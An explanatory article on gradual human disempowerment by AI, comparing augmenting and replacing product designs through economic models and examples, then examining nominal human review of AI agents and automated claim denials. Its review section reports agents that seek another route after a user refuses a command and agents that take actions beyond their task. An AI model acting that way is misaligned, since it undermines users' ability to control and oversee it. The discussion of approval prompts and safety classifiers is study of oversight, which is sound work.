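# Augmentation or replacement: whether AI product design affects human disempowerment

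## Gradual disempowerment and who decides how AI is used

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over roles that once required them. This could happen without anyone seizing control, as firms hire fewer people and officials hand more decisions to software. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe describe a faster process, in which a system outwits its makers and seizes control.

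Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) later gave the idea its name and standard statement. The idea remains a hypothesis. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled well before AI could match people at most kinds of work, the argument would be much weaker.

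People disagree about how far gradual disempowerment concerns the makers of AI products. A developer can build a product that helps a person do a task (augmentation) or one that does the whole task without one (replacement). If people hold influence partly because institutions need them, a market full of replacement products might reduce that influence. The usual reply is that customers and competitors determine how much work goes to machines, whatever any single developer wants.

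### The six claims

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues runs as follows:

1. People live within large systems, such as governments and markets, that broadly deliver what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep the systems in line with human wishes: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' own dependence on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on human labour and thought, people lose some of their power to steer them by either route.
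4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company that grows rich through automation can spend the money on lobbying.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens. In the worst case they cannot secure their own survival.

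"Gradual Disempowerment" calls a system "aligned" if it satisfies what people want to some degree, without claiming that present institutions are just. It uses "implicit alignment" for the influence people have over systems that depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a totalitarian one needs people to staff its police, who may refuse an order. According to the paper, this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

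Deliberate ways of exerting influence also depend on people's economic role. A strike works because the employer cannot easily find other workers, and a boycott works because the shoppers have money. The vote seems more secure, but the authors doubt that it would stay so. If AI took over most jobs and the state supported everyone from taxes on AI profits, citizens would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Redistribution would ease the economic problem by making people rely more on the political system.

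This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The mechanism is clearest in the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century. People therefore buy most of what the economy produces, and their work produces most of it. The paper's example is coffee. Shoppers can rely on finding it because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting in their own interests, keep a long supply chain running. Shoppers can afford it mainly because they also do paid work.

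Earlier machines still needed people to direct them. The calculator took over arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over both the calculation and the judgement in nearly all intellectual work, and competitive pressure to push firms into using it. Wages would then stop being the main way households get money. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households would lose buying power as well as jobs.

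In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. They might live on investments, public payments or a basic income. For example, if households spend 70 in an economy of 100, and later spend 140 in an economy of 1,000, they buy twice as much, but their share of all spending falls from 70% to 14%. Growth figures would look very good, even though most economic activity would now respond to the spending of someone or something other than households.

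Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In the invented example, if these resources had tripled in price, the households' 140 would buy only two thirds as much of them as their 70 did at the start. Producers might also stop supplying goods that only people want, because other customers pay better. Entertainment could remain cheap and plentiful.

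The figures of 70% and 60% describe the present and do not show that either will fall. Labour's share held steady through a century of mechanisation, so the paper's economic case depends on AI differing in kind from earlier technology, which is its weakest point. But reassuring wage data would not settle the matter either. In a simplified model plotted in the paper, following simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for some time as automation spreads and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

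### What an AI agent is

Many of the products that could do a whole task alone are AI agents, a term with no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

A basic chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, checking the result and adjusting the plan until it finishes or needs a person's input. In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic gives the example of filing receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photograph, picks out the vendor and the amount, and submits the expense through the company's software. If the software flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether it should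 look up the expenses policy before trying again.

Four components produce this behaviour: the model, the instructions and limits around it (the "harness"), the tools, and the files and systems it can reach (the "environment"). A developer can make a different product from the same model by changing only the harness, for example by adding a rule that the traveller must confirm every expense before it is submitted.

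This is why it helps to distinguish capability from autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat capability as how well an agent performs on tests, and autonomy as how far its designers let it operate without its user. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has much more autonomy than a far more capable agent that must consult its user before every action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, makes the same distinction but finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is little indication of how much a product leaves for a person to do.

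### Developer, deployer and user

Once a model exists, how much people do alongside it depends on three parties. The developer builds the product and controls the training targets and the product's form, default settings and price. The deployer is the organisation that puts the product to use and decides on staff and workflow. The user operates the product and controls their own attention and any settings the other two have left open.

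A hypothetical tool for motor-insurance claims uses a model that can read the policy, the photographs and the garage's estimate, decide whether the policy covers the damage, calculate a payment and write to the customer. In this example, the model does all this about as well as an experienced claims handler, and that never changes.

The developer can sell that ability in two forms. One opens beside the handler's file, marks the clauses that apply, notes that the photographs do not match the garage's description, and leaves the decision blank. The other takes in claims and sends out payments and refusals, and a handler sees only the cases it flags. Training can favour either form, because a developer who scores the model on how well handlers decide with its help will end up with a different tool from one who scores it on closing files alone. Someone at the firm must also choose whether a payment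 of £400 goes out at once or waits for approval by default. Pricing matters too, since a fee per handler earns the developer more when the insurer employs more handlers, while a fee per closed claim does not require the insurer to employ any.

The insurer can undo much of this. Suppose it receives 1,200 claims a day and has 60 handlers, so each handler gets 20 files and has 24 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. It buys the version that leaves the decision blank, then cuts the team to ten. Each handler now has 120 files and four minutes for each. The decision is still formally theirs, but most of them will write down whatever the tool's notes imply. Conversely, an insurer with the automatic version can send every refusal to a handler who has half an hour to review it and the authority to pay. But the insurer cannot easily restore something the developer left out. If the tool keeps no record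 of the clause behind a refusal, the handler has to review the claim from scratch in that half hour.

The handler has less formal power than either firm, but may be able to switch automatic approval on or off, and can read a file or click past it. Only the handler can choose to pay attention to the file, though a developer can make that easier or harder. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests, and it responded with a mode in its coding product that presents the whole plan for approval at the start. Under the definition that Feng and colleagues use, a user can also be an AI agent that calls on another agent.

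Anthropic concludes from its usage data that an agent's autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". That list leaves out the deployer, and Anthropic can see only some of what deployers do. An agent that seems to run alone, judging by the requests Anthropic receives, may have a person checking its work later. A developer can therefore choose a product's form without learning how many workers its customers kept.

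The sixty handlers are also a very small example of people having influence because they are needed. If the insurer told them to refuse valid claims from poor districts, some would object and one might call a newspaper. Customers have no say in decisions about the tool, but they would lose that protection if the insurer no longer employed the handlers.

### The question about product form

For developers, the question is whether their choice of product form changes how much influence people keep when capability is held fixed. Capability has to be held fixed because a developer could also keep people necessary by building worse systems, which would be a decision about capability.

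Feng and colleagues make a good case that the choice exists. They describe an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy and gets the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the lowest level, the user plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code. Two levels up, the agent plans the research and does the reading, and consults the user on preferences and direction. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over the work. Feng and colleagues make clear that these are sketches of possible designs, which don't show what happens once an insurer has reorganised its office around one of them.

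Some usage data also suggest that autonomy and capability can change independently. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models cannot be the whole explanation. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the number of users was growing fast, their tasks may have changed, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

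People in general could lose influence even if each person who uses an AI agent stays in control of it. For example, a claims tool could leave every remaining handler fully in charge of the files while the insurer needs only a sixth as many handlers. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell beneficial augmentation from a harmful displacement of human influence as an unanswered research question. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of everyday chatbot use, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win because they are faster, and their output expresses values that people working without AI would not have expressed, important work could drift away from human wishes even though people still hold every job.

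No one is obviously responsible for this question, partly because Google DeepMind's plan for making highly capable AI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), puts "structural risks" out of scope. These risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, and often call for new norms or institutions, although Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect some of their technical work to help. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend the plan as the best account of their DeepMind team's overall vision, and structural risk is not among the areas of work they list.

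## How augmentation differs from replacement

In augmentation, a person still does or directs the work, while in replacement no person is needed for it. Which label applies depends on what counts as "the work", which could be a single action (finding a clause in an insurance policy), a task (settling a claim), a whole job, or everything a company's workforce does. The same product can augment people at one level and replace them at another.

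### Actions, tasks, jobs and workforces

The hypothetical tool for motor-insurance claims can be described at all four levels. The insurer could buy the version that leaves the decision blank, then cut its team from 60 handlers to ten.

| Level | What changes at the insurer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The tool finds the clauses that apply, and no handler looks for them | Replacement |
| Task | A handler decides each claim with the tool's notes | Augmentation |
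| Job | Ten people still work as claims handlers and get through more files | Augmentation |
| Workforce | The insurer employs ten handlers instead of 60 | Replacement of 50 people |

The developer could fairly call this tool augmentation because a handler decides every claim, although the 50 people who lost their jobs could also fairly call it replacement. Studies that classify records of AI use as automation or augmentation usually look at single tasks or conversations, so they would miss the change in the last row.

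A machine that replaces a worker at one task can augment the worker's job as a whole. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, all of which the final product depends on. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others, and doing those well becomes more valuable, so the worker's income can rise. The paper concludes that indices which simply add up the automation risk of each task will overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on one another in this way.

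But the person who gains may not be the one who used to do the automated task. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that protecting the set of tasks in a senior job can preserve that job while eliminating a less expert role. For example, a solicitor might benefit from AI that drafts routine letters, while the paralegal who used to draft them has nothing left to do.

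Firms also decide about actions together rather than one at a time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A firm can leave a step to a person, give the person AI to help with it, or include it in an unbroken chain of steps that AI carries out alone. Because of these chains, a step does not always go to whichever of the two is comparatively better at it. A claims handler might be the better judge of the garage's photographs and still lose that step, because AI does the steps before and after it. Fleming, Goehring and Thompson (2026) treat automation as a matter of degree, in which a firm decides how accurate a system to pay for and keeps people for whatever the system cannot handle.

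Some technologies do replace people at every level. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) give the example of the automatic telephone switch in *The Turing Transformation*. Its inventor, an undertaker named Almon Strowger, allegedly wanted to get rid of switchboard operators because one of them was redirecting his customers' calls to her husband, a rival undertaker. Over 200,000 Americans once worked as switchboard operators, but the job has almost disappeared.

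### The five categories

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), offers a finer classification. It calls a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise here means the know-how for a particular task, and it commands high pay only if the task has economic value and few people can do it. For example, air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in the United States controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, whereas a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

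Acemoglu and colleagues then divide technologies into five categories. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks faster | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Uncertain | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting: an existing machine gets better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain | Little change |
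| Automating: a machine takes over a task | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do an expert's task | A pulse oximeter, which lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for existing experts | Uncertain |
| Task-creating: people do work that needs new expertise | Ethernet and fibre-optic cabling | Rises | Rises |

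All five categories raise productivity, and most products combine several. Acemoglu and colleagues call only task creation unambiguously good for workers. For example, when buildings began to need data networks, somebody had to learn to plan, install and maintain them. There had been no market for that expertise, so the new specialists weren't taking work from anyone who already had it. The other four categories can all reduce some workers' pay, even when they help workers overall.

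New tasks have had a large effect. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But a new job title does not guarantee valuable expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery, and Acemoglu and colleagues regard these as closer to an expansion of existing work than to new work. New tasks also do not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation in the United States mainly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required far more education.

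For gradual disempowerment, the last column of the table matters at least as much as pay, because labour's share of income is a rough measure of how much the economy depends on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues treat that share as stable, but Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share of national income in the United States fell from 58% in 1981 to 52% in 2016, and that its share within manufacturing fell from 74% to 46%. They argue that automation has long lowered labour's share and that the creation of new expert tasks has done most to raise it again. If that is right, the share is not inherently stable, and it could fall further if AI automates old tasks without creating enough new ones.

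### How augmentation can cut jobs

Labour-augmenting tools are not clearly good for workers, even though they only make people better at their jobs. Higher output usually lowers prices, and the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers then buy.

**Worked example (invented figures).** Ten workers get an AI tool that makes each of them 2.5 times as productive. Their wages stay the same, labour is the only cost, and competition forces the price down in proportion, to 1/2.5 or 40% of its old level. Economists measure the response of buyers by the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1, customers spend the same total amount after a price change as before it. If it is below 1 they spend less after a price cut, and if it is above 1 they spend more. With a constant elasticity, the quantity sold grows by a factor of 2.5^*e*. Each worker now produces 2.5 times as much, so the number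 of workers needed is

10 × 2.5^*e* ÷ 2.5 = 10 × 2.5^(*e* − 1).

| Elasticity (*e*) | Quantity sold, compared with before | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 6.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 times | 15.8 |

The tool is the same in every row, and it makes every remaining worker more capable. Whether the employer hires or dismisses people depends on customer demand. Motor-insurance claims probably belong near the top of the table, since cheaper claims handling does not make drivers crash more often. Software might belong near the bottom if lower prices lead businesses to commission programs they could not afford before.

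The result also depends on how much of the savings the employer passes on to customers. If it passes on only half, the price falls to 70% of its old level. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to only 1.7 times their old level, and the employer needs 6.8 workers instead of 15.8. This arithmetic leaves out any jobs that customers' savings create elsewhere, so it applies to one industry, not the whole economy.

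### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The categories are easier to judge when several tools serve the same purpose. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three such tools for aircraft maintenance. The occupation had 161,000 workers in the United States in 2024 and median pay of $79,000. To become certified, technicians have to pass federal exams after vocational training or enough supervised experience.

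The Aviation Maintenance Automator combines hard-hat cameras, microphones, and heat and distance sensors with AI that tells the wearer what to do. Its makers claim that "any kid with a screwdriver" could maintain an aircraft with it. They eventually want robots to do the physical work too, but for now airlines need people to follow the instructions. Since those people need no special training, airlines have no reason to pay for it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect technicians' pay to fall even if the robots never work and airlines hire more people.

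The AMT Assistant, a tool for aircraft mechanics and technicians, requires a trained user. The technician uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes, and the tool suggests tests and procedures, fills in the paperwork and advises on regulations. It can also generate realistic cases for practice. Technicians can use it to take on rare and complicated faults that they could not have handled alone. But novices can use it to do some of the work that airlines used to reserve for senior colleagues, who may face more competition as a result. The Assistant is therefore partly task-creating and partly expertise-levelling.

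AMT Liftoff helps the same technicians move into spacecraft maintenance by giving them virtual practice and then live support on the job. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it unequivocally pro-worker because spaceflight companies need new expertise and there are almost no established spacecraft technicians whose pay it could reduce.

That verdict depends on when Liftoff is introduced. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that current trainees will eventually become established workers, who may not welcome a second version that trains their competitors faster. They say this worries them less, since most people dislike competition in practice. But it means that a tool can be task-creating at launch and expertise-levelling a few years later without any change in its design. They also describe Liftoff as unusual, so a developer who wanted to build only unambiguously pro-worker products might find few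 opportunities.

The Automator is also hard to classify. A certified mechanic would call it replacement, because it makes years of training unnecessary. An untrained person who gets a better-paid job with its help could call it augmentation, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. The Automator also makes pilots and cabin crew more valuable by reducing the time aircraft spend on the ground.

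An airline with the Automator still needs people, but it could use almost anyone. A strike by certified mechanics can ground a fleet, but this airline could replace strikers within days. People can lose bargaining power in this way well before robots take over the work, even if total employment rises.

### The problem of scarcity

In a response to the paper, Gans objects that its definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. The definition requires the technology to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives many people a capability makes it less scarce.

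Gans compares expertise-levelling tools to education, which also levels expertise. When few people could read and write, those who could benefited greatly. Universal schooling ended that advantage, yet nobody thinks schooling was bad for workers. Gans suspects that most people would readily call expertise-levelling tools pro-worker, as he does.

Gans applies the objection to one of the paper's examples, a teaching tool that would work out what each pupil finds difficult and suggest lesson plans for small groups. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to give teachers more sophisticated work and perhaps lead schools to hire more of them. Gans likes the idea, but points out that the tool might instead allow more people to teach effectively. That would greatly help places with few good teachers, but it could lower the pay of good teachers elsewhere.

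Acemoglu and colleagues have a partial answer. They call expertise-levelling tools ambiguous, not harmful, and say that a technology can be socially desirable without being pro-worker. Their account of ride-hailing apps fits Gans's point about scarcity. Phone navigation made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets much less valuable and opened the work to almost anyone with a car. Average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018, while their number rose steeply. (The paper gives the rise as around 60% in one place, but its figures of 288,971 and 780,371 drivers imply 170%.) EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a think-tank essay, also argues that employment may rise while wages fall because expertise has become less scarce.

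Gans's objection still holds against using the definition to guide design. A developer can aim to expand what a technician can do, but whether the technician's expertise becomes more valuable depends on how many other people buy the same tool.

The comparison with schooling is less convincing when it comes to influence. Literacy and the Automator both spread a capability widely, but someone who has learned to read can do so anywhere, whoever employs them. An untrained mechanic who relies on the Automator can maintain an aircraft only while the airline provides the tool and the developer keeps it running.

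### When one person's automation helps another

Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that workers lose economic and political bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them. If AI augments people instead, he argues, they keep the power to insist on a share of what it produces. Partly in reply, Agrawal and colleagues argue that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation", so changing the aim of AI research from automation to augmentation may not have the effect that Brynjolfsson wants.

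The model has two tasks, and the product requires equal amounts of both. Only specialists can do the first well, but anyone can do the second. The invented figures below satisfy the model's conditions.

There are 100 specialists and 200 other workers, each of whom can work two hours. Anyone could earn 0.30 an hour outside the industry, or 0.60 in total. Before AI, firms employ only the specialists, each of whom spends an hour on each of two tasks and produces one unit worth 1. Depending on how well they bargain, specialists earn between 0.60 and 1 each, or at most 100 altogether.

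AI then takes over the specialised task, and everyone can spend both hours on the ordinary one. Dividing the work between person and machine wastes 40% of the potential output, and the AI costs 30% of what is left. After paying for the AI, each worker therefore produces 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84. All 300 people now have jobs in the industry, and if they receive the full amount, as is assumed in the model, they earn 252 altogether. A specialist who used to earn 1 loses 0.16, while each of the other 200 gains 0.24.

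Agrawal and colleagues call this a "Turing Transformation". It requires a large group of people whom the specialised task had kept out. If there were only the 100 specialists, as in Acemoglu's earlier version of the model, adopting the AI would reduce their total pay from as much as 100 to 84. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that whose tasks a technology automates matters more than whether it automates any. An engineer can't tell much about a tool's effect on workers in general from whether it automates or augments a particular task.

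Their real-world example is London taxis. Since 1865, drivers have had to pass a test on the city's road network, and most study for it for three or four years. Digital maps now let anyone with a phone find a route just as well. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but many people who could already drive can now earn money by carrying passengers. Acemoglu and colleagues consider much the same facts and acknowledge the opportunities ride-hailing created, but decline to call it pro-worker. The two papers agree about who gained and who lost, and differ mainly over whether an increase in total work can make up for the loss of valuable expertise.

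The case for a Turing Transformation depends on people continuing to do the second task, but AI may take over driving too. Acemoglu and colleagues expect driverless services to benefit passengers and possibly end the work of ride-hailing drivers altogether. In the model, if AI also took over the ordinary task at a low enough cost, firms would need neither the specialists nor the other 200. If AI goes as far as Kulveit and colleagues expect, automation that helps other workers could be only a temporary stage. That is compatible with the argument of Agrawal and colleagues, which is that AI can be good for many workers while it does some tasks and leaves others to people.

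### Empowerment Companion and Amazon Flex

The definitions are harder to apply to two existing products, because in both a person still does the job. A start-up and a social enterprise in the American Pacific Northwest developed Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners. Many of its potential users have disabilities. It reads the work order and gives each cleaner tailored prompts, such as which product will remove a stubborn grease stain, with a video of how to use it. It then checks the result with computer vision and sends the cleaner back to anything that does not meet the contract.

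Amazon Flex is the phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses the drivers who deliver its parcels. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that it differs little technically from Empowerment Companion, a product for cleaners. Yet they call Companion potentially pro-worker and say that Flex is not. They think the difference lies in intention, because Companion's makers want to support cleaners' independence and confidence, while Amazon apparently wants central control over its drivers.

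The four levels do not distinguish between the two products. Cleaners still clean and drivers still deliver, so neither product has replaced them in the task or the job. Both products do some things a supervisor used to do, such as giving instructions and checking work. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect Companion to save employers some training, management time and monitoring.

The products differ in whether they help workers or control them. Defining augmentation as work that a person "does or directs" can hide this difference, because a driver may do all the driving while an app directs it. Directing the work matters a great deal for influence. The claims handlers who might object to an unfair order can do so because they make the decisions, while a worker who only follows prompts has less opportunity to object. It would therefore be better to ask separately who does the work and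 who decides how to do it.

Intention is also a weak basis for classifying products, because it can change with the buyer. A manager could use Companion's visual checks to compare cleaners and dismiss the slowest. Acemoglu and colleagues raise this possibility and say they cannot tell whether employers would profit more by using Companion like Flex. They also cannot say which design works better, or for whom.

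### What a developer can and cannot fix

Even so, a developer can build some of its intentions into a product. Empowerment Companion could show the results of the visual check only to the cleaner, or tell the employer that a room is finished but not how long each person took. It could also let cleaners ignore a prompt without explaining why. A determined employer could still monitor its staff by other means, but doing so would take some effort. For the aircraft tools, the developer decides whether the software needs a trained person's judgement and whether it teaches users anything they can use elsewhere. These choices affect the action and the task, and sometimes the job.

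The developer has much less control over the workforce. It cannot control how many flights passengers will book when maintenance gets cheaper, or how many newly capable technicians will compete for the same jobs. If it learns that an airline plans to dismiss half its mechanics, it can refuse to sell to that airline, but another supplier may make the sale. Acemoglu and colleagues think that market failures also discourage developers from building pro-worker tools. The developer can therefore support a claim that its product "augments workers" only for the people who still use it.

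The same difficulty affects research. Raymond Douglas, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, says in a later list of research projects that the world seems to be aiming for AI agents that replace people. He would like more work on systems that complement people. A commenter doubted that this would delay full automation much, because the most effective way to make AI more helpful to people is probably to make it more capable in general, which would also improve replacement products. Douglas agreed that full automation will probably come eventually by default, but he thought it valuable to prolong the period when a person with AI can do more than AI alone. He also hoped that developers would put less effort into replacements if they knew what else to build.

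*Gradual Disempowerment* leaves open how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement. Economic categories answer only part of that question, since they are about pay and the demand for expertise. A cleaner using Empowerment Companion might earn more but no longer make any decisions about how to clean. A taxi driver might still decide when and where to work, even if they earn less after digital maps arrive.

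## When human review is only nominal

Many organisations that use AI keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must act or give approval before the system's output takes effect. If that person almost never changes the outcome, the review is nominal, and the system makes the decision in practice. The hypothetical insurer that kept only ten of its claims handlers would probably have nominal review.

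Nominal review matters for gradual disempowerment because people can only refuse to go along with an unjust decision if they notice it, and a handler who clicks through the files probably won't notice one.

### What a reviewer needs

For review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, information about it, time to examine it, the competence to judge it, and a reason to stay alert. If any one of these is missing, the review can be nominal.

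Users can have less control over an AI agent than its permission requests suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to allow AI agents to do, points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. Refusing one command may therefore only delay the result. Several participants also described agents that did more than they had asked without crossing a permission boundary, so the users had no request to refuse.

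Approval requests can omit information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users run short of time for review because agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. Users are usually also trying to get their own work done.

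People can become less competent by using the system. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less its operator practices, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence of similar effects from AI, including weaker critical thinking and lost skills, though some of it is preliminary. They add that experts also rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an unfamiliar language.

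Reviewers find it hard to stay alert when nearly everything they review is harmless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical safeguards for a coding agent. One requires the user's approval five times, and the user reads each request. The other requires it hundreds of times, and by the three-hundredth harmless request the user is approving automatically and misses a malicious one. More requests for approval can therefore make an agent less safe, although the example doesn't show how often this happens.

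Even a reviewer with plenty of time can suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion when it is wrong. A related problem is anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Giving the insurer's handlers another ten minutes per file would not necessarily solve this, since they might spend the time finding reasons to agree with the tool.

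### The study of 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, reports the largest direct test of approval prompts. The company used the study to justify a new default, in which an automated classifier, rather than the user, checks each action.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran, even when a tester approved the command. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands.

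| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

(Anthropic gives the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the rest follow by subtraction.) The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. A system that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

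Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why roughly five in six testers approved the command when they had seen few prompts. Most of these testers therefore either did not read it, did not recognise the danger or did not care.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. Anthropic sells the product and was defending a decision about it. The testers would have lost nothing if the code, which wasn't theirs, had been destroyed, and a programmer looking after a company's customer database would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual.

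The fall during sessions is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic doesn't explain how the study chose the position of the dangerous prompt. If careless testers got through more prompts, they would make up more of the group that saw it late, and the figures would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command.

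In a blog post, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) finds it entirely believable that the classifier works better than constantly asking for approval. But he points out that it missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

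Other research supports the general finding, though not the exact rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. The agent took 148 actions that went beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

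Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that review is nominal. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Although some of those rejections may just be requests for a different approach, the difference suggests that people take more interest in decisions about the direction of the work than in a long series of small permissions.

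### Claim denials at Cigna

Nominal review also occurs where people have much more at stake than the testers did. In 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents and former employees, a computer program at Cigna checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

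"We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

These reviewers were qualified doctors with the formal authority to decide, but they had neither the patient's file nor the time to read it. They also had little reason to slow down, because they received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so it could not expect them to catch many of the mistakes. One patient who appealed had been refused payment for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

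A company might want a signature without a review because it saves money. Processing a denial properly could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. The new system made it cheap to deny them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The former executive who led the system's development told ProPublica that manually reviewing every rejection would mean hiring many more doctors. The program allowed Cigna to issue medical denials without employing the people that real review would have required, though it had not taken this work from doctors who were already doing it.

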